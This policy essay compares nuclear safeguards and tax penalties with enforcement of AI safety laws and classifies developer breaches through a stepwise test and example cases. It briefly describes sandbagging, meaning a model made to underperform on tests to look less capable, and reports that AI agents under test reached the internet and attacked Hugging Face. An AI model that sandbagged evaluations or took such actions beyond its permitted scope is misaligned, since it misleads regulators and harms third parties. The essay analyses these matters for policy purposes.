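Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left but measures only 594 kg, so 6 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA uses 8 kg as its "significant quantity" for plutonium, roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. A gap of 6 kg would be alarming if the measurements were perfect. But if the plant can measure its throughput only to within 1%, measurement error alone could produce a gap of 20 kg. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can show whether anyone moved material between measurements.

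A country can instead do undeclared work at a site that inspectors know about. It might put undeclared uranium into a declared research reactor and later extract plutonium from that uranium. The books for the declared material would still balance. Inspectors may find traces of the work by wiping surfaces with cloth and analysing the particles. A rough AI equivalent would be running an unreported training job at a registered data centre.

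Undeclared sites are harder still, because inspectors do not know where to go. The IAEA uses satellite images, trade records and intelligence from governments to find them. Since 1997 it has also asked countries to sign a voluntary Additional Protocol, under which they declare more and let inspectors visit more places.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so a weapons programme in India does not breach it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The IAEA still inspects particular reactors and materials in India, Israel and Pakistan under narrower agreements, but those countries can breach safeguards only at the sites and with the materials those agreements cover.

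Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors can act if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The agency does not have to prove that material has left its declared use or that the country meant to build a bomb. The agency's Statute also tells the Board to report "non-compliance" to the UN Security Council, but does not define the term. The lack of a definition mattered when the Board considered two countries that had both failed to report nuclear work.

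### South Korea in 2004 and Iran in 2005

| | South Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared enrichment | About 0.2 g of uranium in 2000, to an average of 10% and a peak of 77% | Centrifuge tests between 1999 and 2002, to about 1.2%, and laser experiments |
| Undeclared plutonium work | Less than 1 g, in the early 1980s | Small amounts, in the late 1980s and early 1990s |
| Other undeclared material | About 150 kg of uranium metal, made in the 1980s | About 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds, imported in 1991 |
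| How it came out | South Korea told the IAEA in August 2004 | Mostly through IAEA questioning after an Iranian opposition group exposed two sites in 2002 |
| Board's response | A chair's statement in November 2004, with no finding of non-compliance | A finding of non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions |

Uranium for weapons is ideally about 90% uranium-235, so South Korea's scientists got closer to weapons-grade material than Iran's. But they made only a fraction of a gram. The Board called South Korea's failures a matter of serious concern, but noted that the quantities were not significant, the experiments did not appear to have continued and the government was cooperating. It did not report the case to the Security Council.

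Iran's undeclared work was larger and lasted longer, and Iran had tried to hide it. Iranian officials at first denied using nuclear material in centrifuge tests at a workshop in Tehran. When inspectors were finally allowed to take samples there in 2003, they found that Iran had extensively altered the building. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, later described Iran's past conduct as a policy of concealment, although his agency had found no evidence at that stage that the undeclared work was part of a weapons programme.

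Secrecy alone was not always a breach. Iran had been building a large enrichment plant at Natanz without telling the IAEA, but its agreement at the time required design details only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so Iran did not yet have to report the plant. The centrifuge tests in Tehran did break the rules, because they used nuclear material.

The differences in scale, concealment and cooperation are good reasons for treating the two countries differently, but they do not fully explain the labels. The IAEA had set out most of Iran's failures in November 2003, and the Board criticised them without finding non-compliance. At the time, Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment. In August 2005, after the diplomacy had gone wrong, Iran resumed uranium conversion, an earlier step in making nuclear fuel. The next month the Board found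 Iran in non-compliance, citing failures already described in the 2003 report.

South Korea was also a close ally of the United States, and its confession was less spontaneous than it looked. Its Additional Protocol, which required wider declarations and allowed more intrusive visits, had taken effect in February 2004, and the IAEA had already found traces of plutonium in samples from a site in Seoul. Under the UK test for tax disclosures, HMRC would probably class South Korea's disclosure as prompted, because the country had reason to believe that inspectors were about to find out. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, later argued that the Board should have found South Korea in non-compliance too. That would have been more consistent, since the Board could have used the same label for both countries and responded more gently to the one that had cooperated.

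### The Board's findings on Iran since 2025

The Board found Iran in non-compliance again on June 12, 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), the day before Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The Board decided that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and past activities at several undeclared locations (Anews, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks*, 2026).

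After the Israeli and American strikes that month, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones. The main problem shifted from undeclared material to declared material that inspectors could no longer check. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* gives the agency's earlier estimate of about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, that would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the stock would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency told member states that it could not give the stockpile's size, composition or location.

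In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand information and access from Iran. The resolution refers to Iran's "continued failure to remedy its non-compliance over the past 12 months", which fits the 2025 date for the finding of non-compliance, although Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to the June 2026 meeting.

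On September 9, 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. One of the 35 members did not take part because it had not paid what it owed the agency, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*, a Bulgarian news report. The Board had last reported Iran in 2006, after which the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. Those sanctions were suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal and came back into force in 2025.

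The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to take new action, because Russia and China have vetoes there and opposed the Board's decision. Both countries and Iran said in a joint statement that the decision had no legal basis. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that, before the June vote, the three had also accused Western countries of politicising the agency.

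Iran's ambassador argues that the strikes have made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". If true, that could excuse some of the delay in inspections, though it is a weaker excuse for not supplying updated records of the material. A UK tax tribunal would have to decide whether the excuse was good before it upheld a penalty for carelessness. The Board can consider the excuse, but each member country may vote for its own reasons.

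### Who can compel the evidence

HMRC can send a taxpayer a formal notice demanding documents and penalise anyone who ignores it. The taxpayer cannot withdraw from UK tax law in response, but it can appeal to a tribunal, which can cancel or reduce a penalty. Because the tribunal has to give reasons, it is harder to call one company's breach careless and another's deliberate on the same facts.

HMRC's powers are weaker abroad, because foreign banks and companies are harder to reach and some governments share much less tax information than others. The law partly compensates with higher penalties, which give people more reason to be honest but do not help HMRC find the money. For income tax, capital gains tax and inheritance tax, the maximum penalty for deliberate and concealed inaccuracies rises from 100% to 150% or 200%, depending on the territory.

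The IAEA depends on governments to sign an agreement, admit inspectors and keep admitting them. In 1993 it asked North Korea for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance, and the country later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb. However, the Board can act when inspectors are unable to verify something. This is useful when a government refuses access, because proving what is inside a closed building might be impossible.

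Neither model fits AI developers exactly. Schedule 24 covers inaccurate documents, while separate UK penalties apply to people who file nothing, so the schedule has no direct equivalent for Brook's missing risk summary. Arden's false letter to the Attorney General is a closer match, since the schedule covers any document that HMRC is likely to rely on to decide what someone owes. Schedule 24 also sets penalties as a percentage of unpaid tax, and there is no such amount when a developer hides a training run.

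The tax model is still more useful for Arden and Brook, because both are in California, where a court can order them to produce records. Calder has made no declaration that a foreign regulator could check, and it has no duty to admit the regulator's inspectors. Even the IAEA is better placed with most countries, because they have signed safeguards agreements.

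## A step-by-step test for classifying an AI case

A test for AI cases has to start by establishing whether the developer has a duty, because that may be in dispute. Tax officials and nuclear inspectors can usually skip this step because they start with someone who clearly has one.

The table lists six questions in order. Officials would run the test separately for each duty under each law, because a company can comply with one duty while breaking another.

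| Question | Answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did a binding AI rule cover this developer, model and date? | No | Activity outside any regime, or lawful avoidance if the developer arranged this to defeat the rule's purpose |
| 2. Does an exemption hold? | Yes | The same, for the duties that the exemption removes |
| 3. Which duty did the developer breach? | None | Compliance, or lawful avoidance if it engineered its way into a lighter category |
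| 4. Did it make every declaration it owed, truthfully and on time? | No | Unreported activity |
| | Yes, but it breached a substantive duty | Open breach, unless it knew |
| 5. Did it know that it was breaking the rule? | Yes | Deliberate evasion |
| 6. Did it conceal the facts? | Yes | Deliberate evasion with concealment, the most serious grade |

Coverage depends on the date as well as the company and the model, so nobody can breach New York's RAISE Act before January. A duty can also begin before anyone can enforce it. The EU's duties did, so a provider that ignored them in early 2026 still broke the AI Act. If the answer to the first question is "no", no AI rule applied, but fraud and negligence law still bind the company.

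An exemption may remove all of a company's duties or only some. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) notes that the AI Act fully exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Open-source models are only partly exempt, as their providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The open-source exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, which normally includes those above 10^25 FLOP.

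The test should record a breach even when it carries no fine. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report has still broken the law, even if the Attorney General cannot collect this penalty.

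Lateness can be hard to judge. California developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, so a company that has not noticed an incident is not yet late. Large developers can also replace the quarterly deadline for risk summaries with another reasonable schedule, if they give it to the state in writing. If Brook had proposed a six-monthly schedule, its missing quarterly summary might not have been a breach.

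### Why the order matters

Secrecy counts against a company only if a regulator had a right to the facts. All AI companies keep secrets from competitors, so an official who began by looking for concealment would suspect almost every one of them.

Starting with what someone knew causes a similar mistake. Suppose a manager writes, "Keep this run under the threshold so the law doesn't apply." The message shows that she knew the law and planned around it, but if the run stayed under the threshold, she obeyed it. The same message would be damaging evidence if the run went over and the company told nobody.

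The order also saves work. Officials can often check dates, revenue and places of sale from public records, but proving what a company knew usually takes internal messages or a witness. If the case ends at the coverage question, officials don't need to gather that evidence.

Investigators will not always receive the evidence in this order. In Arden's case, officials may have to prove the concealment first and use it to work out the true amount of compute, but they still cannot call the case deliberate evasion until they have shown that the law applied. A legislature could help them by creating a presumption like the one the FAO plan applies to non-member ships, so that a developer that destroyed its records would count as covered unless it could show otherwise.

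### Cases with two labels and cases with none

Deliberate evasion, unreported activity and activity outside any regime are overlapping categories, and some cases fit none of them. Arden's missing filings are both unreported activity and deliberate evasion. This overlap helps a prosecutor, who can use public records to prove that the filings are missing and pursue that breach even if the evidence of knowledge is too weak to prove deliberate evasion.

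An open breach fits none of the three, because a rule applied, the company declared everything it had to, and it did not knowingly break the rule. Officials could easily neglect such cases because they involve no lie or missing form, but a careless failure to secure model weights could do more harm than a year of late paperwork.

A case can also change category. If a company finds an innocent mistake and then hides it, the case becomes deliberate evasion from the day the company starts hiding it.

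Lawful avoidance can put a provider outside every regime, but the provider may also still be covered by one. For example, a provider can lawfully keep its model's training compute just below 10^25 FLOP to avoid the AI Act's heavier duties, but it must still meet the Act's basic ones.

### Lawful avoidance

Yew and colleagues use the term "avoision" for conduct on the line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. They include a strategy in their study of the AI Act only if it meets three criteria:

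1. It complies with the letter of the Act, which excludes unlawful evasion.
2. It runs contrary to the Act's intent in some way.
3. It makes economic sense, for instance because it costs less than complying.

The third criterion is hard to apply to frontier developers. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. For a model that costs €500 million to develop, €400,000 is trivial, but 17% is €85 million. A frontier developer may care more about delay, or about having to disclose what its model can do, than about either sum.

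They sort the strategies into three tiers, according to how much of the Act still applies to the company afterwards.

**Scope.** A company can try to stay outside the law. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that escaped the rules. An AI company might similarly try to earn money from Europe while arguing that it had not placed a system on the European market. A recital in the Act's preamble addresses part of this problem. To prevent circumvention, the Act should also cover foreign companies if they intend people in the EU to use their systems' output, according to the recital.

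**Exemptions.** Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a "scientific research" exemption from international whaling rules. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for one of Japan's Antarctic programmes were not for purposes of scientific research. That programme had looked like avoidance but was therefore a breach. An AI company that labelled a commercial product "research" would run the same risk.

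A company that cannot escape a law may still try to qualify for a category with lighter duties. According to Yew and colleagues, Chrysler designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck under US environmental rules, which were less strict for light trucks than for passenger cars. Under the AI Act, companies have similar reasons to avoid the systemic-risk category and the role of provider, which carries the most duties.

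Sandbagging, one of the strategies in the category tier, does not seem to meet the paper's own criteria. It means making a model underperform on tests so that it looks less capable than it is. Yew and colleagues compare it to the devices that Volkswagen installed in cars to reduce emissions during testing, but Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States over those devices. A developer that rigged a test to mislead a regulator would be concealing facts, and if the model belonged in the stricter category, this would be deliberate evasion.

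The paper offers little evidence about how often companies avoid the AI Act, because Yew and colleagues found little documentation of it and often used examples about whales and light trucks instead. They published in June 2025, two months before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, so we can infer almost nothing from the lack of cases then about what companies have done since.

### Whether the law should look at purpose

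Tax authorities deal with some avoidance by looking at an arrangement's purpose. Under the UK's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, HMRC can cancel a tax advantage if obtaining it was a main purpose of the arrangement and nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. HMRC must first get the opinion of an independent panel. A similar rule for AI might still cover a developer that split up a company or a training run mainly to escape the law.

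The argument for such a rule is that lawmakers cannot foresee every arrangement. Amending a statute can take years, and in the meantime a model just under a threshold may be as dangerous as one just over it. A general rule would also make loopholes less valuable, because a company could not be sure one would work.

The objection is that companies need to know in advance what the law requires. A developer has to decide how to run its safety programme before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. It can't plan properly if an official may later decide that a model below the published threshold was covered. Officials could also use a vague rule selectively against companies they dislike.

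Purpose is also harder to judge in AI than in tax. A contrived tax scheme often has no point except to save tax, whereas a smaller training run saves money and electricity, and engineers may have chosen it for those reasons. Yew and colleagues count using smaller models to stay under the threshold as possible avoidance, but smaller models also make AI cheaper for everyone. They acknowledge that loopholes sometimes lead to socially useful innovation.

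Specific rules can close many gaps with less uncertainty. SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer gains nothing by moving its sales to a sister company. Yew and colleagues recommend clearer definitions of the AI Act's scope, technical standards for what counts as open source, and independent risk assessments. The Act also allows the Commission to classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold.

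Using that power first seems better than relying on a general anti-avoidance rule. It addresses the danger whatever the developer's motives, and the developer learns of its new duties before anyone can punish it for breaking them. Lawmakers could reserve a purpose test for arrangements that have no plausible technical or commercial explanation.

### Four invented cases

**Dunmore** is a Texas company that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it only in the United States. It refuses to disclose the model's size and deletes its training logs after each project. A former employee tells a newspaper that Dunmore is covering up a dangerous model. The model is below the compute thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. It is above the EU's, but Dunmore does not offer it there, so no AI rule applies and the case ends at the first question. Deleting the logs was not concealment, because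 no regulator had a right to them, but it makes the compute figure harder to confirm. A careful official would want to see invoices for chips or cloud services before closing the file.

Ellery, in Lyon, trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP for its own research and has no duties under the AI Act at that stage. In September it sells access to 200 companies and calls the service a "research preview". Its lawyers advise that the research exemption still applies, so Ellery does not notify the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk. The exemption almost certainly no longer applies, because research is no longer the model's sole purpose, so the missing notification is classified as unreported activity.

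Whether it is also deliberate evasion depends on what Ellery told its lawyers. If the lawyers knew about the 200 customers and Ellery believed their advice, Ellery made a mistake about the law. If an executive told the lawyers that nobody was paying, she knew their advice was based on false information, and that advice would be poor evidence of good faith.

**Farrow** is a large developer in California. Its published framework promises that two employees must approve any access to the model's weights. A faulty software update turns off the second approval, and for six weeks any of 40 engineers could copy the weights on their own, though none do. Farrow finds the fault, fixes it and describes it in a public post. SB 53 applies, and Farrow's failure to follow its framework is a substantive breach. Farrow does not owe the state an incident report, because nobody took the weights or was hurt.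 This is an open breach through carelessness.

Now suppose that Farrow's head of infrastructure had turned off the check to meet a launch date, knowing that the framework forbade it. The weights would have been exposed for the same six weeks, but if her knowledge counts as the company's, this is deliberate evasion. Announcing the decision the same day would not change that. "Evasion" is an awkward word for something done openly, but the announced version matches HMRC's "deliberate but not concealed" grade.

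**Garnet**, also in California, earns $800 million a year. It stops a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to stay below the state's threshold, which is lawful avoidance. Six months later, another team adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning and releases the updated model. The total is now

9.5 × 10^25 + 0.8 × 10^25 = 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP

so Garnet has become a large frontier developer. It has no published framework and no transparency report for the new version. This is unreported activity, even if nobody at Garnet added up the figures.

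If a manager did add them up and told the team to record the extra training under another project, Garnet concealed the facts and the case becomes deliberate evasion. Garnet was also probably covered from the start if its original training plan included the later reinforcement learning, since California counts the compute that a developer intends to use. The first six months would then not have been lawful avoidance.

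### The SB 53 allegations against OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

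OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project said that this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's tests had not shown long-range autonomy, but the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure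 autonomy and was relying on proxy tests. The Midas Project doubted the result because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Most of the test is easy to apply here. In its reply, OpenAI neither disputed that SB 53 applied to it nor claimed an exemption. The dispute is about whether it broke its substantive duty to follow its own framework. On the public evidence, any breach was an open one, because OpenAI published both the risk rating and its interpretation of the wording. To call it deliberate evasion, the state would need evidence that people at OpenAI believed the safeguards were mandatory and released the model anyway.

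The Midas Project's best point is that OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the release. SB 53 allows developers to change their frameworks if they publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Courts often interpret unclear contracts against the party that drafted them, which would hurt OpenAI. But courts also tend to interpret laws that impose penalties narrowly, and which approach a judge would take to a safety plan that a company wrote for itself is hard to predict.

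The Midas Project made a second allegation in September. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and states in it that the document is its official framework under SB 53. The framework describes four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets out three risk tiers for every kind except manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as still exploratory. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

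OpenAI repeated that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach to serious risks.

If OpenAI never assessed the models against the missing tiers, it may have failed to follow its framework, which would be a substantive breach. If it did the assessment but left out the results, that would be a reporting breach, classified as unreported activity, because SB 53 requires the transparency report for each new model to summarise the results of the safety assessments. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but OpenAI's internal assessment records should show it.

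The allegation is also stronger for loss of control than for cybersecurity. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, meaning that Astra could carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. That rating is close to the newer framework's top cyber tier, so the public received much of the same information under another label. Omitting loss of control is more serious because SB 53 names it as a danger and, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess it.

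Even there, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". A court would have to decide whether a developer can qualify a commitment in its legal framework so heavily that the commitment becomes almost impossible to break.

No regulator or court appears to have ruled on either allegation. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since acted against OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*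 (2026). He sued the company in November.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about how closely it monitored its tests, and answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with his office.

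If Bonta proves that OpenAI knowingly misled the public about its safeguards, the case will look much more like deliberate evasion than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex does. The thin reply to the subpoenas is weaker evidence, because a company can lawfully object that a demand is too broad.

The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which is specific to AI. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that other statutes forbid, so SB 53 could still be relevant. But the state may find it easier to make a case under the general laws alone. SB 53 penalises a developer for departing from its published framework, and breaking an internal policy left out of that framework may not count. In a nuisance case, the state can argue that the testing endangered the public, regardless of what OpenAI had promised.

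## Unreported activity: missing, late and wrong filings

Unreported activity includes late, wrong and missing reports. A late report is easy to spot from its date. A wrong report can look complete until an official compares it with other records, and when a report is missing, the official has nothing to compare. The hard parts are finding these breaches and deciding which are honest mistakes.

### What is due, to whom and by when

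| Filing | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU: notice that a model reaches 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider knows that it will |
| EU: summary of training data | The public | When the model goes on the market |
| EU: serious incident report | AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California: transparency report | The public | By the release of each new or substantially modified model |
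| California: critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California: summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| New York: critical safety incident report | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| New York: disclosure statement about the company | The same office | January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect |

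In California, the deadline drops to 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The EU requires reports "without undue delay" and sets no fixed deadline, but the Code of Practice gives its signatories between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

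A company that fine-tunes someone else's model publishes a training-data summary covering only the data it added, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025). A provider that keeps training a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

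The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. But the official template lets providers give broad ranges for the size and make-up of the data, so a provider can file on time and still reveal little. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises these ranges as too vague.

Every provider must also keep technical documentation of the model's training compute, training time and energy use, which the AI Office can request at any time. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

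### When a developer knows that it will cross the threshold

The EU's two weeks can start before a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, because the provider may already know that it will. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, list six points at which a developer might know:

| Point | Timing | What the developer has | Drawback of notice at this point |
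|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Early design ideas and the most compute it could use | Very uncertain |
| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | A model design, with a rough size and amount of data | The compute estimate is still loose |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A design that it has tested in small trial runs | The method may still change |
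| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to two weeks before | A final configuration and reserved chips | The regulator has little time to prepare |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | The first measurements of compute used | The company has already committed the money |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | The final total | Too late for prevention |

The study argues for the fourth point, when the company commits its chips to pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from most of its data. By then the trial runs have produced a reliable estimate, but the company has not yet used most of the compute. The study estimates that a 10^25 FLOP run costs roughly $7 million. A company that commits that much money will have worked out how long it needs the chips, so it can hardly claim afterwards that it did not know.

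This may not give the regulator any warning before training starts. If a company commits its chips five days before training and takes the full two weeks to notify, the notice arrives nine days after training starts. The study is also inconsistent about when companies commit their chips. Its table puts this at most two weeks before training, but its summary puts it at three to four weeks. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that companies keep their development processes largely private, and that much of the guidance comes from limited data and informal conversations with employees. The six points are useful for organising an investigation, but the dates are too rough to prove that a notice was late.

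The European Commission similarly says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so notice can be due before the model exists. A company training a model for European customers therefore cannot wait until launch to notify the Commission.

The study recommends further notices when training ends and when the model is final. The first notice would state the number and type of chips, how hard the company expects to run them, and how long training should take. These details would make later checks much easier because the company would have committed to figures before knowing whether the total compute would be inconvenient.

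### A model that crosses the threshold late

Halden, an invented company in Milan, trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and plans to sell it in the EU. By the usual approximation, this takes

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

which is 10% below the threshold. Halden then adds a stage of reinforcement learning, which improves the model by rewarding good answers. This uses another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP:

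9.0 × 10^24 + 1.2 × 10^24 = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

The second stage starts on September 1 and runs for 30 days at a steady 4 × 10^22 FLOP a day. Halden has 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP left before the threshold, so it crosses after 25 days, at the end of September 25. The deadline for notice depends on what Halden had planned:

| Halden's plan | When it knew | Last day for notice |
|---|---|---|
| It planned both stages from the outset | March 25, when it committed chips to both | April 8 |
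| It added the second stage in the summer | August 20, when it committed the extra chips | September 3 |
| It planned a shorter second stage, then extended it | September 20 | October 4 |
| It never added up the total | It did not know | October 9 |

Notice for the same model could therefore be due in April or in October. In the last case, Halden's ignorance makes it less blameworthy, but its notice is still late because the two weeks run from the crossing itself. To choose among the four dates, officials would need the training budget and the chip reservations, which are better evidence of the plan than people's memories.

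Halden's total is only 2% above the threshold, and the formula can be off by more than that. Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. An error of that size in either direction would put Halden's total anywhere from 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware estimate has the same problem. Suppose Halden used 4,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, for 75 days of pre-training. At 35% of peak speed, they performed 9.1 × 10^24 operations. At 40%, they performed 1.04 × 10^25, and the model crossed the threshold before the second stage began. According to the study, chips typically run at 20% to 60% of their peak during language model training, so a company that guesses this figure can be badly wrong, though its logs should show the true figure.

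Honest developers may also disagree about what to count. A recital in the AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by another model) in the total. The study would exclude this compute if the developer could reuse the data for other models, partly because the amount is so hard to trace. A provider that followed the study on this point could under-report in good faith.

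The study is less reliable elsewhere. It proposes a 20% significance threshold, below which a training technique might not need detailed tracking. Halden's second stage is about 12% of its total, so the proposal could leave out the stage that takes the model over the Act's compute threshold. The study also suggests that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for models whose weights take only a few simple values. It gets this number by dividing 6 by the energy saving, but the Act counts operations, regardless of how much energy each one uses. Using 0.16 for Halden's pre-training would give 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 38 times too low.

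Other mistakes are hard to excuse, such as leaving out a training stage that appears in the company's own budget or reporting a lower chip speed than the one in its logs. Honest mistakes are likely to raise the reported total sometimes, so officials should look more closely at a company whose approximations all lower it.

A company this close to the threshold can avoid most of the trouble by notifying early. The Act lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk even if it exceeds the threshold. That argument is hard to make before the model exists, but Halden could compare its design with models the AI Office already knows.

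### Checking the compute that developers declare

Erben and colleagues distinguish under-reported compute from undeclared models. If Halden reports too little compute, the AI Office still knows about the model and has a number to check, but if Halden files nothing, officials first have to discover that the model exists.

The easiest way to check a declared model is to require both estimates of its training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design, and compare them. Energy use during training can provide a third estimate. The AI Office already has the power to request all three. The study treats a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, according to the same study. A company that used 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9.5 × 10^24 could therefore explain the gap as an ordinary difference between estimates.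 The comparison also relies on the company's own records, which a careful company could falsify so that the estimates agree.

Cloud companies keep separate records to bill their customers. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for two months is probably training a large model. The number of chips, their speed and the rental period give an upper limit on the compute, but they do not show how much of it went into one model. A developer could also split the work between several cloud companies. Some developers belong to the same corporate group as their cloud provider, which makes the records less independent.

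The legal obstacles are bigger than the technical ones. The study finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the AI Office to demand data from cloud companies, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. It suggests that developers voluntarily ask their cloud provider to confirm their figures. Honest companies would find this useful, but dishonest ones would presumably decline. Officials might still use a refusal to decide where to look next.

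### Finding models that nobody has declared

Cloud companies could also help find undeclared models by identifying every customer with access to a large amount of compute, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, contained a version of this rule for foreign customers. An EU version would need other governments' help to reach most data centres.

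Regulators could also map large computing clusters and ask the owners what they are training. The same US order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A European map with this threshold would miss Halden, whose 4,000 chips have a combined peak of 4 × 10^18, or one twenty-fifth as much. A threshold low enough to include Halden would also include many clusters that do other work. Regulators could use satellite images and energy data to look for hidden clusters, but the study proposes reserving such intrusive methods for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

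Officials can also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, because models trained with more compute generally perform better. This requires only access to the model, so officials could do it even if the developer has filed nothing. But training methods keep improving, so a developer that trains efficiently could appear to be hiding compute. An unusually good score therefore justifies little more than a request for documents.

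Employees are probably the best source on a run that a company has deliberately concealed. EU whistleblower protection covers breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has opened a reporting tool. But employees can report a breach only if they notice it, and at Halden nobody may have done the calculation. Chips that log their own work could one day settle many of these questions, but according to the study, the technology is not yet available and would require cooperation from governments and chipmakers around the world.

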